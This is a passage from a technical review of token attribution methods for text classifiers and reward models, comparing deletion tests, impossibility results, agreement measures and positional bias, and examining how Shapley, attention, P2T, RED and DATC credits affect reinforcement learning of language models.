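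On SST, however, AttnLRP has the better deletion score. A bigger problem for using leave-one-out as the reference is that it has a worse deletion score than both variants on both datasets, and on IMDB its score is about half of theirs. A full review usually states its verdict several times, so removing any one word changes little, and leave-one-out gives too little weight to words that matter jointly. The deletion curves capture this joint effect because they remove many words together. Both tests intervene on the same model, but the best-scoring method differs between them.

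Both tests rank integrated gradients last on both datasets, although a different baseline might improve their scores. On IMDB their deletion score is below zero, while a random order should score about zero. So intervention can rule out a method for a given model even when it can't show which of the best two is better.

You et al. also found a flaw in AttnLRP that can be shown without a deletion test. The method can give different attributions to networks that compute the same function in different orders. Suppose a network multiplies three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. If it multiplies the first two and then the third, splitting relevance in half at each step gives 6, 6 and 12. Multiplying the last two first gives 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives 24 to every input in both cases. They found the same effect in two small image classifiers that compute one function in different orders. AttnLRP's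 attributions for the two classifiers had a correlation of only 0.79.

Two networks that compute the same function respond identically to every change in the input, so if their attributions differ, at least one attribution is wrong as a description of how the output depends on the input. Attention weights have the same weakness, as the "New York" example showed. A defender could answer that an attribution describes the computation and not just the function, but then the attribution shouldn't guide edits to the text.

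These are classifiers with about a hundred million parameters, and the tests removed words by hiding them with the attention mask. Nobody appears to have run the comparison on a reward score.

### What a complete attribution cannot predict

The poor results of integrated gradients might be specific to BERT. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove something more general about integrated gradients and Shapley values. They imagine a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, for example that the output rises or that it falls when feature $j$ increases slightly. The theorem has these conditions:

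- The attribution method is complete. It is also linear in the sense that, if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution that its own function would give it.
- The feature can vary continuously within a distance $\delta$ of its current value, and the baseline puts some weight outside that interval.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine either behaviour near the input with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size meet this condition.

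Specificity is the probability that the user correctly keeps the first hypothesis, in the worst case over all models for which it is true. Sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly rejects it, in the worst case over all models for which the second is true. For every rule by which the user might decide,

$$\text{Specificity} + \text{Sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves a sum of exactly 1, so no rule based on the attribution has a better guarantee than guessing.

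Two models with a single feature can give it the same attribution but respond in opposite directions when it changes. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. The first model is $f(x) = x$. The second rises in a straight line to 1.2 at $x = 0.8$ and then falls to 1 at $x = 1$. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both models. But raising $x$ a little from the input raises the output of the first model and lowers that of the second. Completeness ties the attribution to the total change in output from the baseline, which doesn't determine the slope at the input. For the same reason, a zero attribution doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the feature.

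The theorem limits what a user can infer from methods such as integrated gradients, which satisfy both of its requirements. Sarpong and Commey wrongly cite it as proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that plain gradients, which are not complete, can always reveal whether a sufficiently small change matters.

A theorem about the worst case over all models could be irrelevant to the models people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore prove that, for a family of simple polynomials with a random coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong about the local direction more than a quarter of the time. They also trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but none on text. Integrated gradients and SHAP, an implementation of Shapley values, did about as well as guessing in almost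 all experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

For tokens, the theorem covers changes near the current input that stop short of the baseline, such as swapping "excellent" for "good" or nudging an embedding. It does not cover deleting a token, which goes all the way to the baseline. In both models of the one-feature example, the attribution of 1 is exactly the drop in output when $x$ returns to 0. Complete attributions can still fail to predict the effect of a deletion because tokens interact. In the three-token response, $b$ has a Shapley value of 0.75, but deleting it raises the score by 0.5.

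Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a change of at least $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. Testing $n$ random values never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real change with probability of at least

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

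With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five evaluations are enough for a probability of 92 per cent. The number needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together, and Bilodeau and colleagues put it at about 20,000 for ten features. A developer who suspects that one sentence made a response win a comparison can therefore rewrite that sentence a few times and see how the preference margin changes. A developer who doesn't know which of 200 tokens to suspect cannot test every combination, and still needs an attribution to decide what to test.

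## The view that disagreement comes largely from how attributions are compared

On this view, much of the reported conflict between methods arises because the comparison requires exact tokens, a fixed cut-off, or a strict order among nearly equal values. For example, if one attribution highlights "the" in "the refund policy" and another highlights "policy", a token-level comparison counts this as disagreement, even though both point to the same phrase and a developer who wants to know which sentence to rewrite doesn't need the exact token.

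### Ranks, values and scale

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, illustrate the problem with the sentence "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great." One imaginary method gives the first six words values rising from 0.01 to 0.06 and "great" 1.00. Another gives the six words the same values in reverse and "great" 0.80. Kendall's correlation is −0.43, although both methods give "great" by far the highest value. Pearson's correlation, which compares the values rather than their ranks, is 0.99. Jukić and colleagues therefore recommend Pearson's correlation, which was higher than Kendall's in their tests on text classifiers.

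Much of that increase comes from the different scales of the two coefficients. For normally distributed values, a Pearson correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.33. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients on DistilBERT had Kendall correlations of 0.10 to 0.13 and Pearson correlations of 0.20 to 0.27, which is weak agreement on either measure. A single large value can also dominate Pearson's coefficient, which falls from 0.99 to −1 in the example when "great" is removed. If two attributions of a reward score both give an enormous value to one special token, they will correlate almost perfectly, whatever their values for the rest of the response.

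Researchers often rescale attributions before comparing them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides each attribution by the sum of its absolute values, because the size of integrated gradients depends on the scale of the embeddings. This makes sizes comparable. Unlike the changes of baseline that Koenen and Wright studied, it does not change the ranking or Pearson's correlation.

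### Letting the attribution set the cut-off

A fixed top-$k$ list may separate two tokens with almost equal attributions, or include tokens that barely matter. The procedure that Kamp and colleagues proposed in 2023 instead sets $k$ from the peaks in each attribution:

1. Write out the attributions in the order of the text.
2. Mark every token whose attribution is higher than those of both its neighbours.
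3. Discard the marked tokens that are not above the text's mean attribution.
4. Take the remaining peaks as the important tokens. Their number is $k$.

For attributions of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, the mean is 0.39 and the peaks are the second and fourth tokens. The fifth token has a higher value than the second, but it isn't a peak because the procedure treats it as part of the same signal as the fourth. The procedure selects only high values, so it also misses tokens that lowered the reward score unless the user takes absolute values first.

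Their measure of agreement is the share of methods that selected a token, averaged over all tokens that at least one method selected. For two methods, it equals $(1+J)/2$, where $J$ is the Jaccard index, so it ranges from 0.5 when the lists share no tokens to 1 when the lists are identical.

Kamp and colleagues compared six methods on their DistilBERT classifier of sentence pairs. Dynamic $k$ averaged 4.5 for Partition SHAP, a Shapley approximation that groups tokens, and 7.3 for integrated gradients. Human annotators had marked four words on average. Compared with a fixed $k$ of 1, dynamic $k$ raised agreement only for the two outliers, by 0.10 for gradient times input and 0.01 for integrated gradients. Compared with a fixed $k$ of 4, the gains were 0.02 and 0.01, and compared with a fixed $k$ above 5, there was no gain.

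According to the paper's abstract, the advantage of the other methods disappears with dynamic $k$, but these gains are too small to eliminate it. In follow-up work with the same procedure, LIME and Partition SHAP still had an agreement of 0.78, while the agreement of gradient times input with any other method did not exceed 0.60.

### Comparing phrases instead of tokens

In the follow-up, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) used a parser to divide each text into short phrases, or spans. They counted a span as selected if a method had selected any token in it. This regroups existing token attributions instead of computing Shapley values for whole spans.

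They found good evidence that methods can select the same phrase but different words within it. In 1,963 two-word phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships", the plain gradient selected the noun 99 per cent of the time. In almost half of those cases, gradient times input selected the determiner.

Average agreement between pairs of methods was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for spans, which correspond to Jaccard indices of 0.22 and 0.38. But the texts averaged 24 tokens and only 15 spans, and two selections overlap more easily when there are fewer units. If a whole response were treated as one span, the methods would always agree perfectly.

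Kamp and colleagues compared their results with chance. Random selections had an agreement of 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for spans. The actual agreement was 0.07 higher for tokens and 0.12 higher for spans, so spans seemed to gain more. However, the random selections were sized for a $k$ of 4, and dynamic $k$ selects more than that. A fairer test in the paper shuffles each method's attributions within a text and reruns the procedure. Averaged over the six methods, agreement with the shuffled versions was 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for spans. By this measure, agreement is only about 0.03 above chance for both, and spans no longer have an advantage.

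Integrated gradients agreed more with their own shuffled values than with any other method. Kamp and colleagues responded by changing the cut-off to the mean of the positive attributions only. This lowered $k$ to between 3.3 and 4.6, and every method then passed the test.

A defender of spans can reply that agreement about phrases is useful even if it is easier to reach, because people edit text in phrases. For prefix differences, grouping tokens also removes noise. If every prefix score contains an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between any two has an error variance of $2\sigma^2$ however far apart they are, so a paragraph's total credit has no more error than a single token's. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) suggests combining token-level rewards into longer chunks because the rewards for single tokens may be too noisy.

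Comparing spans can also hide a disagreement that matters. If one method credits "not" in "not safe" and another credits "safe", a span comparison counts this as a match, even though the methods may have detected different things about the reward model.

### What a method favours and what the model uses

Neither remedy helps if one method tends to select the start of a text and another the end. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) measured the same six methods' preferences for positions and types of token, using two classifiers, BERT (110 million parameters) and the newer ModernBERT (149 million).

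They began with artificial texts of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and labelled them at random. The classifiers therefore had nothing to learn and performed at chance level. Across 1,000 test texts, an unbiased attribution method should give its highest score equally often to each position and each type of token.

Kamp and colleagues trained each classifier ten times with different random seeds and compared the resulting distributions of top tokens. Their measure was the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They calculated it in three ways:

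- Between seeds, to find out how much a preference depends on the randomness of training.
- Between a method's pooled distribution and an even spread, which captures the preferences of model and method together.
- Between one method and the other five on the same model. The model is constant here, so any difference must come from the methods.

On BERT, the distance from an even spread of positions was 0.39 to 0.53 for the plain gradient and 0.11 to 0.23 for integrated gradients, depending on the dataset. ModernBERT had a weaker average position preference than BERT on two datasets and the same on the third, but stronger preferences for particular tokens on all three.

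In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the others was also the furthest from an even spread of positions. The same was true for token types in four of the six. Kamp and colleagues cautiously infer that an outlying explanation is more likely to be unreliable. But the two measures are mathematically linked, because if five methods spread their top tokens almost evenly, a sixth that does not will be far from both the even spread and the other five.

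The design shows that attribution methods have their own biases, but it can't show which method misdescribes the model. A classifier trained on random labels still computes some function of its input, and that function may respond more to the first token than to the tenth. A plain gradient that gives the first token a higher score could therefore be correct. Deletion tests might have shown which method was more accurate, but removing tokens changed the predicted probabilities by an average of at most 0.07.

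For natural text, they joined three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, in all six possible orders. If a classifier relies only on content, its strongest evidence should appear equally often in each position. Both classifiers distinguished the two kinds of text almost perfectly. BERT's attributions were skewed slightly towards the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. For ModernBERT on texts with causal statements, the distance from an even spread was 0.11 under Partition SHAP and 0.01 under LIME, so whether the model appeared to have a position bias depended on the method.

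### Averaging the rankings

Someone with several conflicting attributions can also combine them. For the three-token response from the second section, averaging the ranks from leave-one-out, the Shapley value and the assumed attention weights gives:

| Token | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Attention | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.00 |
| $b$ | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.33 |
| $c$ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |

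The combined ranking is $c, a, b$. If prefix differences replace attention, the average ranks are 1.33 for $a$, 3 for $b$ and 1.67 for $c$, so $a$ comes first. The consensus depends on which methods are included, and two nearly identical methods give their shared ranking double weight.

Averaging attributions instead of ranks can give a relevant token a score of zero. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) gives the example of three methods that assign a feature $v$, $v$ and $-2v$. The mean is zero, though every method marks the feature as relevant. The paper instead averages the ranks of the absolute values and subtracts a penalty when the signs conflict.

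Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024) study weighted averages of different methods' attributions in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*. They prove that, for quality measures based on squared error, the error of a weighted average equals the weighted average of the methods' errors minus a term that measures how much the methods differ from the combined result. Disagreement is therefore useful, but the proof guarantees only that the combination does at least as well as the methods do on average. They also measured how much attributions for image classifiers changed under small changes to the input. A plain mean was more stable than the best individual gradient-based method on only one of five networks, while a weighted average tuned for stability beat every individual method on all five.

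The main objection to averaging is that methods can share a mistake. Suppose a token has a correct attribution, and each of $M$ methods reports it with the same bias $b$ plus an independent error of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected squared error of the mean is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M}$$

With $b = 0.3$ and $\sigma = 0.6$, the expected squared error of the average is 0.45 for one method and 0.15 for six, and it stays above 0.09 however many methods are averaged. Tuning the weights doesn't lower that limit, because they sum to one and leave $b$ unchanged.

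A defender can reply, as Kamp and colleagues did in 2024, that methods that work differently will share fewer mistakes. This argument is sound for sampling error in LIME or Shapley estimates, but weaker for mistakes caused by a shared baseline.

Checking attributions against interventions can improve how they are combined. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) describe simply averaging a language model's attention heads as unreliable. They learn a weight for each head from the effects of removing tokens, and their method performed about as well as approaches that remove tokens many times for each text. The attention-based credits in the first section weight all heads equally.

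Training can also make a model's attributions agree more closely. Jukić and colleagues penalised hidden states for moving away from their tokens' embeddings, which raised the average Kendall correlation on DistilBERT from 0.18 to 0.36 for one dataset. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, added a penalty for disagreement between two attribution methods to the training loss and examined the trade-off with performance. Both approaches produce a new model, so they can't explain a score that an existing reward model has given.

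A more cautious option is to report only the orderings on which all attributions agree. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) does this across several equally good models, and the same rule works across methods. In the three-token example, leave-one-out, the Shapley value and prefix differences all place $a$ and $c$ above $b$, so the rule keeps those two orderings and leaves $a$ and $c$ unranked relative to each other. If attention is included as a fourth method, no ordering is common to all four.

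### Long responses scored at the last token

No published study appears to have tested dynamic top-$k$, span-level comparison or averaging across methods on reward models. The evidence on reward models concerns position, which is a likely source of shared bias because most of these models output the score at the last token.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* reports that standard reward models give largely incoherent scores in the middle of a response and meaningful ones only near its end. Prefix differences will then assign much of the credit to late tokens, even if the deciding evidence came earlier. *Speculative Prefill* (2025) notes that attention in language models also depends on position and tends to be high for the first few tokens and those closest to the output.

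Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, found a similar pattern with a gradient method related to integrated gradients. They slid a ten-word window over texts so that each word occupied every position, and measured how much each position contributed to predicting the next word. In four language models, including Llama-3-8B, recent positions mattered more with each layer. The pattern was almost the same on scrambled text, which rules out the content of the text as the cause. They used only one method, so the pattern could still come from the method rather than the model, although recent words may well matter more for predicting the next one.

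A bias toward later tokens moves the highlights by a few words in a 20-token text, but in a response of several paragraphs it can move them from the answer to a closing offer of further help. A developer might then conclude that the offer raises the reward score.

However, the reward model may really depend on the end of the sequence. In *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, Zang (2025) masked HH-RLHF prompts and responses from the front, and the reward model's accuracy stayed stable until about 80 per cent of the text was masked. Zang attributes this to attention that neglects earlier tokens. A simpler explanation is that the two sequences in a pair share the conversation and differ only in the final reply, so most of the masked text could not have distinguished them.

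The reordering design that Kamp and colleagues used in 2025 could show whether a bias toward the last point in a response comes from the attribution method or the reward model. A developer can take a response with several independent bullet points, put them in different orders, and delete each point in turn. If the last point always gets the highest attribution but deleting it lowers the score no more than deleting the others, the bias comes from the method. If deleting the last point always lowers the score the most, the reward model itself gives more weight to the end.

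## Judging an attribution by the policy it trains

Much of the work on token attributions of reward scores comes from researchers who want to train language models with them, and who judge an attribution by the model it produces. But the attribution that trains the better model does not necessarily describe the reward score better, so a training run alone cannot settle a disagreement between methods.

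### Why training needs credit for single tokens

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the language model in training. It writes a response one token at a time, the reward model scores the result, and the algorithm makes each written token more or less likely. Let $s_t$ be the gradient of token $t$'s log-probability with respect to the policy's parameters, and $c_t$ the token's credit. The update from one response is

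$$u = \sum_t c_t\, s_t$$

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several responses to the same prompt and gives each an advantage,

$$A = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r$ is the response's reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The offset $C(x)$ from the first section cancels. Every token of the response gets the same credit, $c_t = A$. If a response answers correctly but then invents a source, and still beats its group's average, GRPO reinforces the invention as strongly as the answer. Such errors average out over many samples, because invented sources turn up more often in below-average responses. Token credit is an attempt to get there with fewer samples.

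Proximal policy optimization (PPO) accepts a separate reward at every token. It scores each token by comparing the total reward from that token onward with a learned estimate of the usual total. When the only reward comes at the end, the actual total is the same for every token, so PPO has the same difficulty.

### Turning one reward into many

Most of these methods start from attributions defined in the first section. Chan and colleagues give each token its share of the final position's attention, multiplied by the score. RED gives each token its prefix difference. *Grad2Reward* (2026) uses gradient times input, computed on a judge model (a language model that grades responses).

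Koo and colleagues combine their LIME and Shapley-style attributions using adjustable weights. They set the weights with Bayesian optimization, a search method for quantities that take a lot of computation to measure, which tries one setting and uses the result to choose the next. The search favours whichever attributions train a good policy, whether or not they describe the reward model accurately.

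*SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values. It scores a response with some parts missing by replacing those parts with blank spaces. The parts are single tokens in short responses, and phrases from a parser or whole sentences in longer ones. To reduce computation further, it uses Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that adds or removes groups of parts as blocks. This cuts the number of scores needed for $N$ parts from $2^N$ to a multiple of $N^2$. Each part's value becomes a reward at that part's last token.

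*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* uses the gradient estimate of null-token replacement, in a method called P2T (process-to-token). It works with process reward models. If a reasoning step $s$ has reward $R_s$ and $I_i$ is the estimated effect of replacing token $i$, the token's reward is

$$R_i = R_s + \eta\, w_i R_s, \qquad w_i = \frac{|I_i|}{\sum_{j \in s} |I_j|}$$

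with $\eta = 0.5$ by default. Training adds this reward to an advantage based on whether the final answer is correct. Every token therefore gets the full reward of its step, and the attribution decides only who gets the extra half. A token with 20 per cent of its step's total influence gets 1.10 times the step's reward, and one with 1 per cent gets 1.005 times.

### Shapley values against attention

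Cao and colleagues used PPO to train policies with four kinds of reward: a single reward at the end, the reward split equally among all tokens, attention credit, and their own Shapley credit. They averaged results over five random seeds. The tasks were film reviews scored by a sentiment classifier, summaries scored by a reward model with one billion parameters, and replies to instructions scored by a reward model with three billion.

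| Mean test reward | Single final reward | Equal shares | Shapley credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Training with Shapley credit also earned more reward than training with attention credit on all three tasks. A language model judge comparing the two preferred the Shapley-trained policy's summaries 60.3 per cent of the time and its replies to instructions 54.9 per cent of the time.

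Attention and Shapley attributions differed widely on the score for one film review, which called some scenes "disturbing to sit through" but the story "powerful and moving". Attention gave most of the credit to the closing full stop and hardly any to the words that express an opinion. Shapley gave "moving" 4.0 and "powerful" 2.2, with negative values for parts of the complaint. The Shapley credit looks far more sensible for a sentiment classifier's score, though Cao and colleagues did not check it by deleting the words.

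The training results can't show which property of the Shapley credit helped. Shapley credit can be negative, it comes from removing text instead of from attention weights, and on longer responses it applies to phrases or sentences instead of tokens. Training with attention credit summed over the same phrases or sentences would have separated the effect of using these larger units from the effects of the other two properties.

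### Four kinds of credit from the same starting point

The most direct comparison so far comes from Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, who tested P2T, RED and uniform credit against their own method, DATC. The idea behind DATC is that reinforcing a token also makes its alternatives less likely, so a token's credit should depend on what else the policy might have written. The method has four steps:

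1. Compute the gradient $f_t$ of the reward score with respect to the embedding of each token in the response.
2. For every token $b$ in the vocabulary, estimate how much better it would score at position $t$ than the policy's average choice there: $C_t(b) = f_t^\top \big(W_b - \sum_c p_t(c) W_c\big)$, where $W_b$ is the embedding of $b$ and $p_t(c)$ is the policy's probability for token $c$.
3. Estimate how the score responds when training makes the written token $a_t$ more likely: $d_t = \frac{1}{\sigma}\big[q(1-q)\, C_t(a_t) - \sum_{b \neq a_t} p_t(b)^2 C_t(b)\big]$, where $q$ is the policy's probability for $a_t$.
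4. Convert the products $A d_t$ into positive weights $w_t$ with a mean of 1, none above 4 or below one quarter, and give each token the credit $A w_t$.

For the written token, $C_t(a_t)$ has the same form as P2T's estimate, except that DATC compares the token with a blend of everything the policy could have written there instead of with padding.

All runs in the comparison started from the same policy, Qwen3-14B-Base after brief fine-tuning, and used the same reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The policy sampled eight responses to each of 2,000 prompts. The figures are percentage win rates on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, benchmarks in which a language model judges the policy's answers against reference answers.

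| Credit | Reward score | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 3.75 | 7.00 | 3.15 |
| Uniform (GRPO) | 10.87 | 37.39 | 28.49 |
| P2T | 10.96 | 36.40 | 29.68 |
| RED | 6.14 | 13.21 | 22.30 |
| DATC | 13.35 | 49.57 | 39.31 |
| DATC, weights shuffled | 10.73 | 32.62 | 26.99 |
| DATC, without direction | −4.02 | 1.53 | 1.23 |

Seven people also chose the best of four anonymous responses to each of 120 prompts. DATC won 78 prompts, uniform credit 20, P2T 18 and RED 4, the same order as on AlpacaEval.

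Hu and colleagues ran the whole comparison themselves and do not explain how they adapted P2T and RED to it. They tried three caps on DATC's weights, which gave AlpacaEval win rates from 41.49 to 49.57, and report no similar search for P2T or RED. DATC helped most in this setting, raising the AlpacaEval win rate by 12.2 points. In three other combinations of policy and reward model, where they compared it only with uniform credit, the gains were 0.9, 2.9 and 5.5 points. The gain of 0.9 is smaller than the standard deviation across DATC's three seeds.

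P2T may have performed about the same as uniform credit because the credit it assigned was nearly uniform. A standard reward model scores the whole response at once, so P2T would have to treat several hundred tokens as a single step. If Hu and colleagues kept the formula above, a token with 2 per cent of the total influence got only 1 per cent more than the response's reward. DATC can give one token 16 times as much credit as another. The comparison therefore changes both the attribution and how strongly credit is redistributed.

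RED's poor result could have a similar explanation. RED was developed to supply a reward at every token, and PPO would sum these rewards from each token onward. In GRPO, however, a token's credit multiplies only its own gradient. If Hu and colleagues used prefix differences directly as credits, a phrase that set up a later success received no credit for that success. Reward models also often give incoherent scores in the middle of a response, which would have hurt RED under either algorithm.

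A fairer test would put each attribution through the same procedure for turning numbers into weights. Hu and colleagues did this only for the variant without direction, which replaces $d_t$ with the product of the lengths of the two gradients behind it. The policy ended up worse than it started. The way the procedure handles unsigned numbers is enough to explain this, though Hu and colleagues conclude that direction is essential. A token with a large unsigned value gets a high weight when its response scores above average and a low weight when it scores below. If the token appears in one response of each kind, with advantages of 1 and −1, its credits can be 4 and −0.25. The net credit is then 3.75, where uniform credit would give zero, so this variant keeps reinforcing the token whether or not it helps.

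### The choice of null token

P2T's own experiments vary parts of the attribution while keeping the rest of the training fixed. The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the figures are average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. Training on the correctness of the final answer gave 48.0 per cent. Adding the step rewards without any token credit raised this to 50.6, and the full method reached 53.8. The null token made the following difference:

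| Null token | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8 |
| Average embedding of the vocabulary | 52.5 |
| Zero embedding | 51.4 |
| End-of-turn marker | 50.3 |

With the end-of-turn marker as the null token, training with token credit did no better than training without token credit. Accuracy differed by 3.5 points between the best and worst null tokens, slightly more than the 3.2 points that token credit added with the best one. Changing the process reward model made about as much difference, with accuracies ranging from 50.0 to 53.8.

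*Unlocking Token Rewards* attributes the marker's poor result to its meaning. The marker signals that a response is complete, and completeness is part of what the reward model judges, so inserting the marker adds evidence instead of removing it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Each null token defines a different exact quantity (the change in score from inserting that token), and the gradient estimate may be closer for some tokens than for others. Low accuracy could therefore mean that the marker is a bad baseline, or that the gradient estimate is inaccurate for it.

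The experiment on signs is harder to reconcile with the idea that truer attributions train better policies. P2T uses only the size of each token's influence. Suppose a correct step has a reward of 1 and its three tokens have influences of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1. P2T gives the tokens rewards of 1.30, 1.15 and 1.05, so the token that lowered the score gets more than the one that raised it slightly. A signed version gives them 1.30, 0.85 and 1.05, which matches the attribution better. However, it reached an accuracy of 52.6 per cent, compared with 53.8 per cent for P2T.

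The paper suggests this is because positive and negative terms within a step don't balance. The signs may also be wrong, since they come from a linear estimate of a large change. If so, discarding them would remove noise. The paper doesn't report variation between training runs, so a difference of 1.2 points may not be reliable. At the least, P2T's success is not evidence that its token rewards correctly identify which tokens helped.

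### When every redistribution has the same best policy

Cao and colleagues prove that their Shapley credit leaves the best policy unchanged. The reward at token $t$ in their method is

$$R_t = R_t^{\text{KL}} + \alpha\, \phi_t + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{1}[t = T]\; r(x,y)$$

where $T$ is the last token, $\phi_t$ is the Shapley credit and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the reward they spread out. The term $R_t^{\text{KL}}$ is a standard penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The theorem has two main conditions:

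- The credits of each response sum to its reward score.
- Later rewards count as much as earlier ones, so there is no discounting.

Under these conditions, the rewards for any response add up to $r(x,y)$ plus the penalties, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Every policy therefore has the same expected total reward as it would with a single final reward, so the same policies are optimal under both schemes.

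This proof holds for any credits that add up to the score, whether they are Shapley values, attention credit, equal shares or random numbers. All such schemes give the same expected total for every policy, not just the best one, so they also give the same exact gradient. Two of them can train different policies only because they differ in the noise of the updates or in how well the algorithm handles their credits. The results then measure how easy the credits are to learn from, not how well they describe the reward model.

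Dividing the reward equally among tokens uses no information about which ones mattered, but it raised the test reward from 6.86 to 7.73 on film reviews and lowered it from 6.93 to 6.17 on instructions. Spreading the reward can change the outcome this much on its own, so a gain from another redistribution doesn't necessarily come from crediting the right tokens.

An attribution can change which policy is best if rewards are discounted or if the credits don't sum to the response's score. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a point credited at token 200 counts for only 0.13 of a point credited at token 1, so moving credit to an earlier token raises the discounted total. Cao and colleagues make the credits sum to the score by defining the value of the empty response as zero. If a program instead uses the reward model's score for blank text, the credits sum to the response's score minus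 the blank text's score. The blank text is as long as the response, so if its score varies with length, the best policy may change.

PPO can also favour a different policy when the theorem's conditions hold, because it scores a token only by the rewards from that token onward. Suppose that after "New" the policy can write "York", for a total reward of 1, or "shoes", for 0.7. As in the first section, each word of "New York" has a Shapley value of 0.5. In "New shoes", the second word earns the whole 0.7. PPO therefore scores "York" at 0.5 and "shoes" at 0.7, since the other 0.5 for "New York" went to "New", which the policy had already written. The policy learns to write "New shoes", even though "New York" has the higher total reward.

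This happens because the Shapley value of an early token depends on the tokens that follow it. Cao and colleagues present their theorem as a case of potential-based reward shaping, a classical result about extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged. The result requires each step's extra reward to be the difference between the values of the text before and after that step. Prefix differences meet this requirement, unlike Shapley values. In the example, prefix differences give "York" 1 and "shoes" 0.7, so PPO would learn the better phrase. RED thus has the stronger guarantee under PPO. Its poor result in the comparison by Hu and colleagues does not weaken that guarantee, because they used GRPO.

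The theorem doesn't cover P2T or DATC. P2T adds the step rewards to the advantage, which changes the total. DATC keeps each response's average credit at $A$, but each token's weight multiplies only that token's gradient, so the average update can point in a different direction from GRPO's. These methods may train better policies because they optimize a slightly different objective.

Hu and colleagues prove a weaker result for DATC. Its weights raise the reward at least as much as uniform weights do in a linear model of the reward score that treats each position separately. Across 100 batches, they also found a Spearman correlation of 0.62 between this predicted gain and a second estimate that accounts for the policy's shared parameters. Both estimates use the same reward gradients, so the correlation doesn't show whether those gradients predict how changing the text affects the score.

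### Useful credit and accurate credit

DATC shows most clearly why good training credit can be a poor explanation. Suppose only two tokens are possible at some position, the policy wrote the first with probability $p$, and the reward gradient rates it $D$ points above the second. The formula for $d_t$ then simplifies to

$$d_t = \frac{2p(1-p)^2 D}{\sigma}$$

With $D = \sigma = 1$, the credit is 0.25 if the policy gave the token a probability of $p = 0.5$, and 0.0002 if $p = 0.99$. This makes sense for training, because reinforcing a token that the policy writes anyway achieves little. But the reward model gives the same text the same score whatever the value of $p$, so an explanation of that score should not change with the policy either. Someone who read DATC's weights as an explanation would conclude that the token with $p = 0.99$ contributed almost nothing to the score.

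Training results also depend on how much compute the attribution method uses, which is unrelated to what the reward model responds to. On the summaries, policies trained with token-level and phrase-level Shapley credit reached similar rewards after the same number of steps, but 1,000 steps took 48 GPU-hours with tokens and 7 with phrases. For the same number of GPU-hours, token-level Shapley credit led to lower rewards than attention credit.

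Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, using mathematics problems where a program checks the final answer and there is no reward model. They cut each solution into six segments and sampled up to four continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the chance of success at that point, and a segment's credit is the change in that estimate across the segment. This credit resembles a prefix difference, with an estimated probability in place of a reward score.

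With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, segment credit beat uniform credit by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates, but its continuations took 91 per cent of all generated tokens. Segment credit trailed by 14.3 points when both methods generated the same number of tokens, and by 7.8 points when they had the same training time. The segment credits were the same in all three comparisons, so the ranking can't measure their accuracy.

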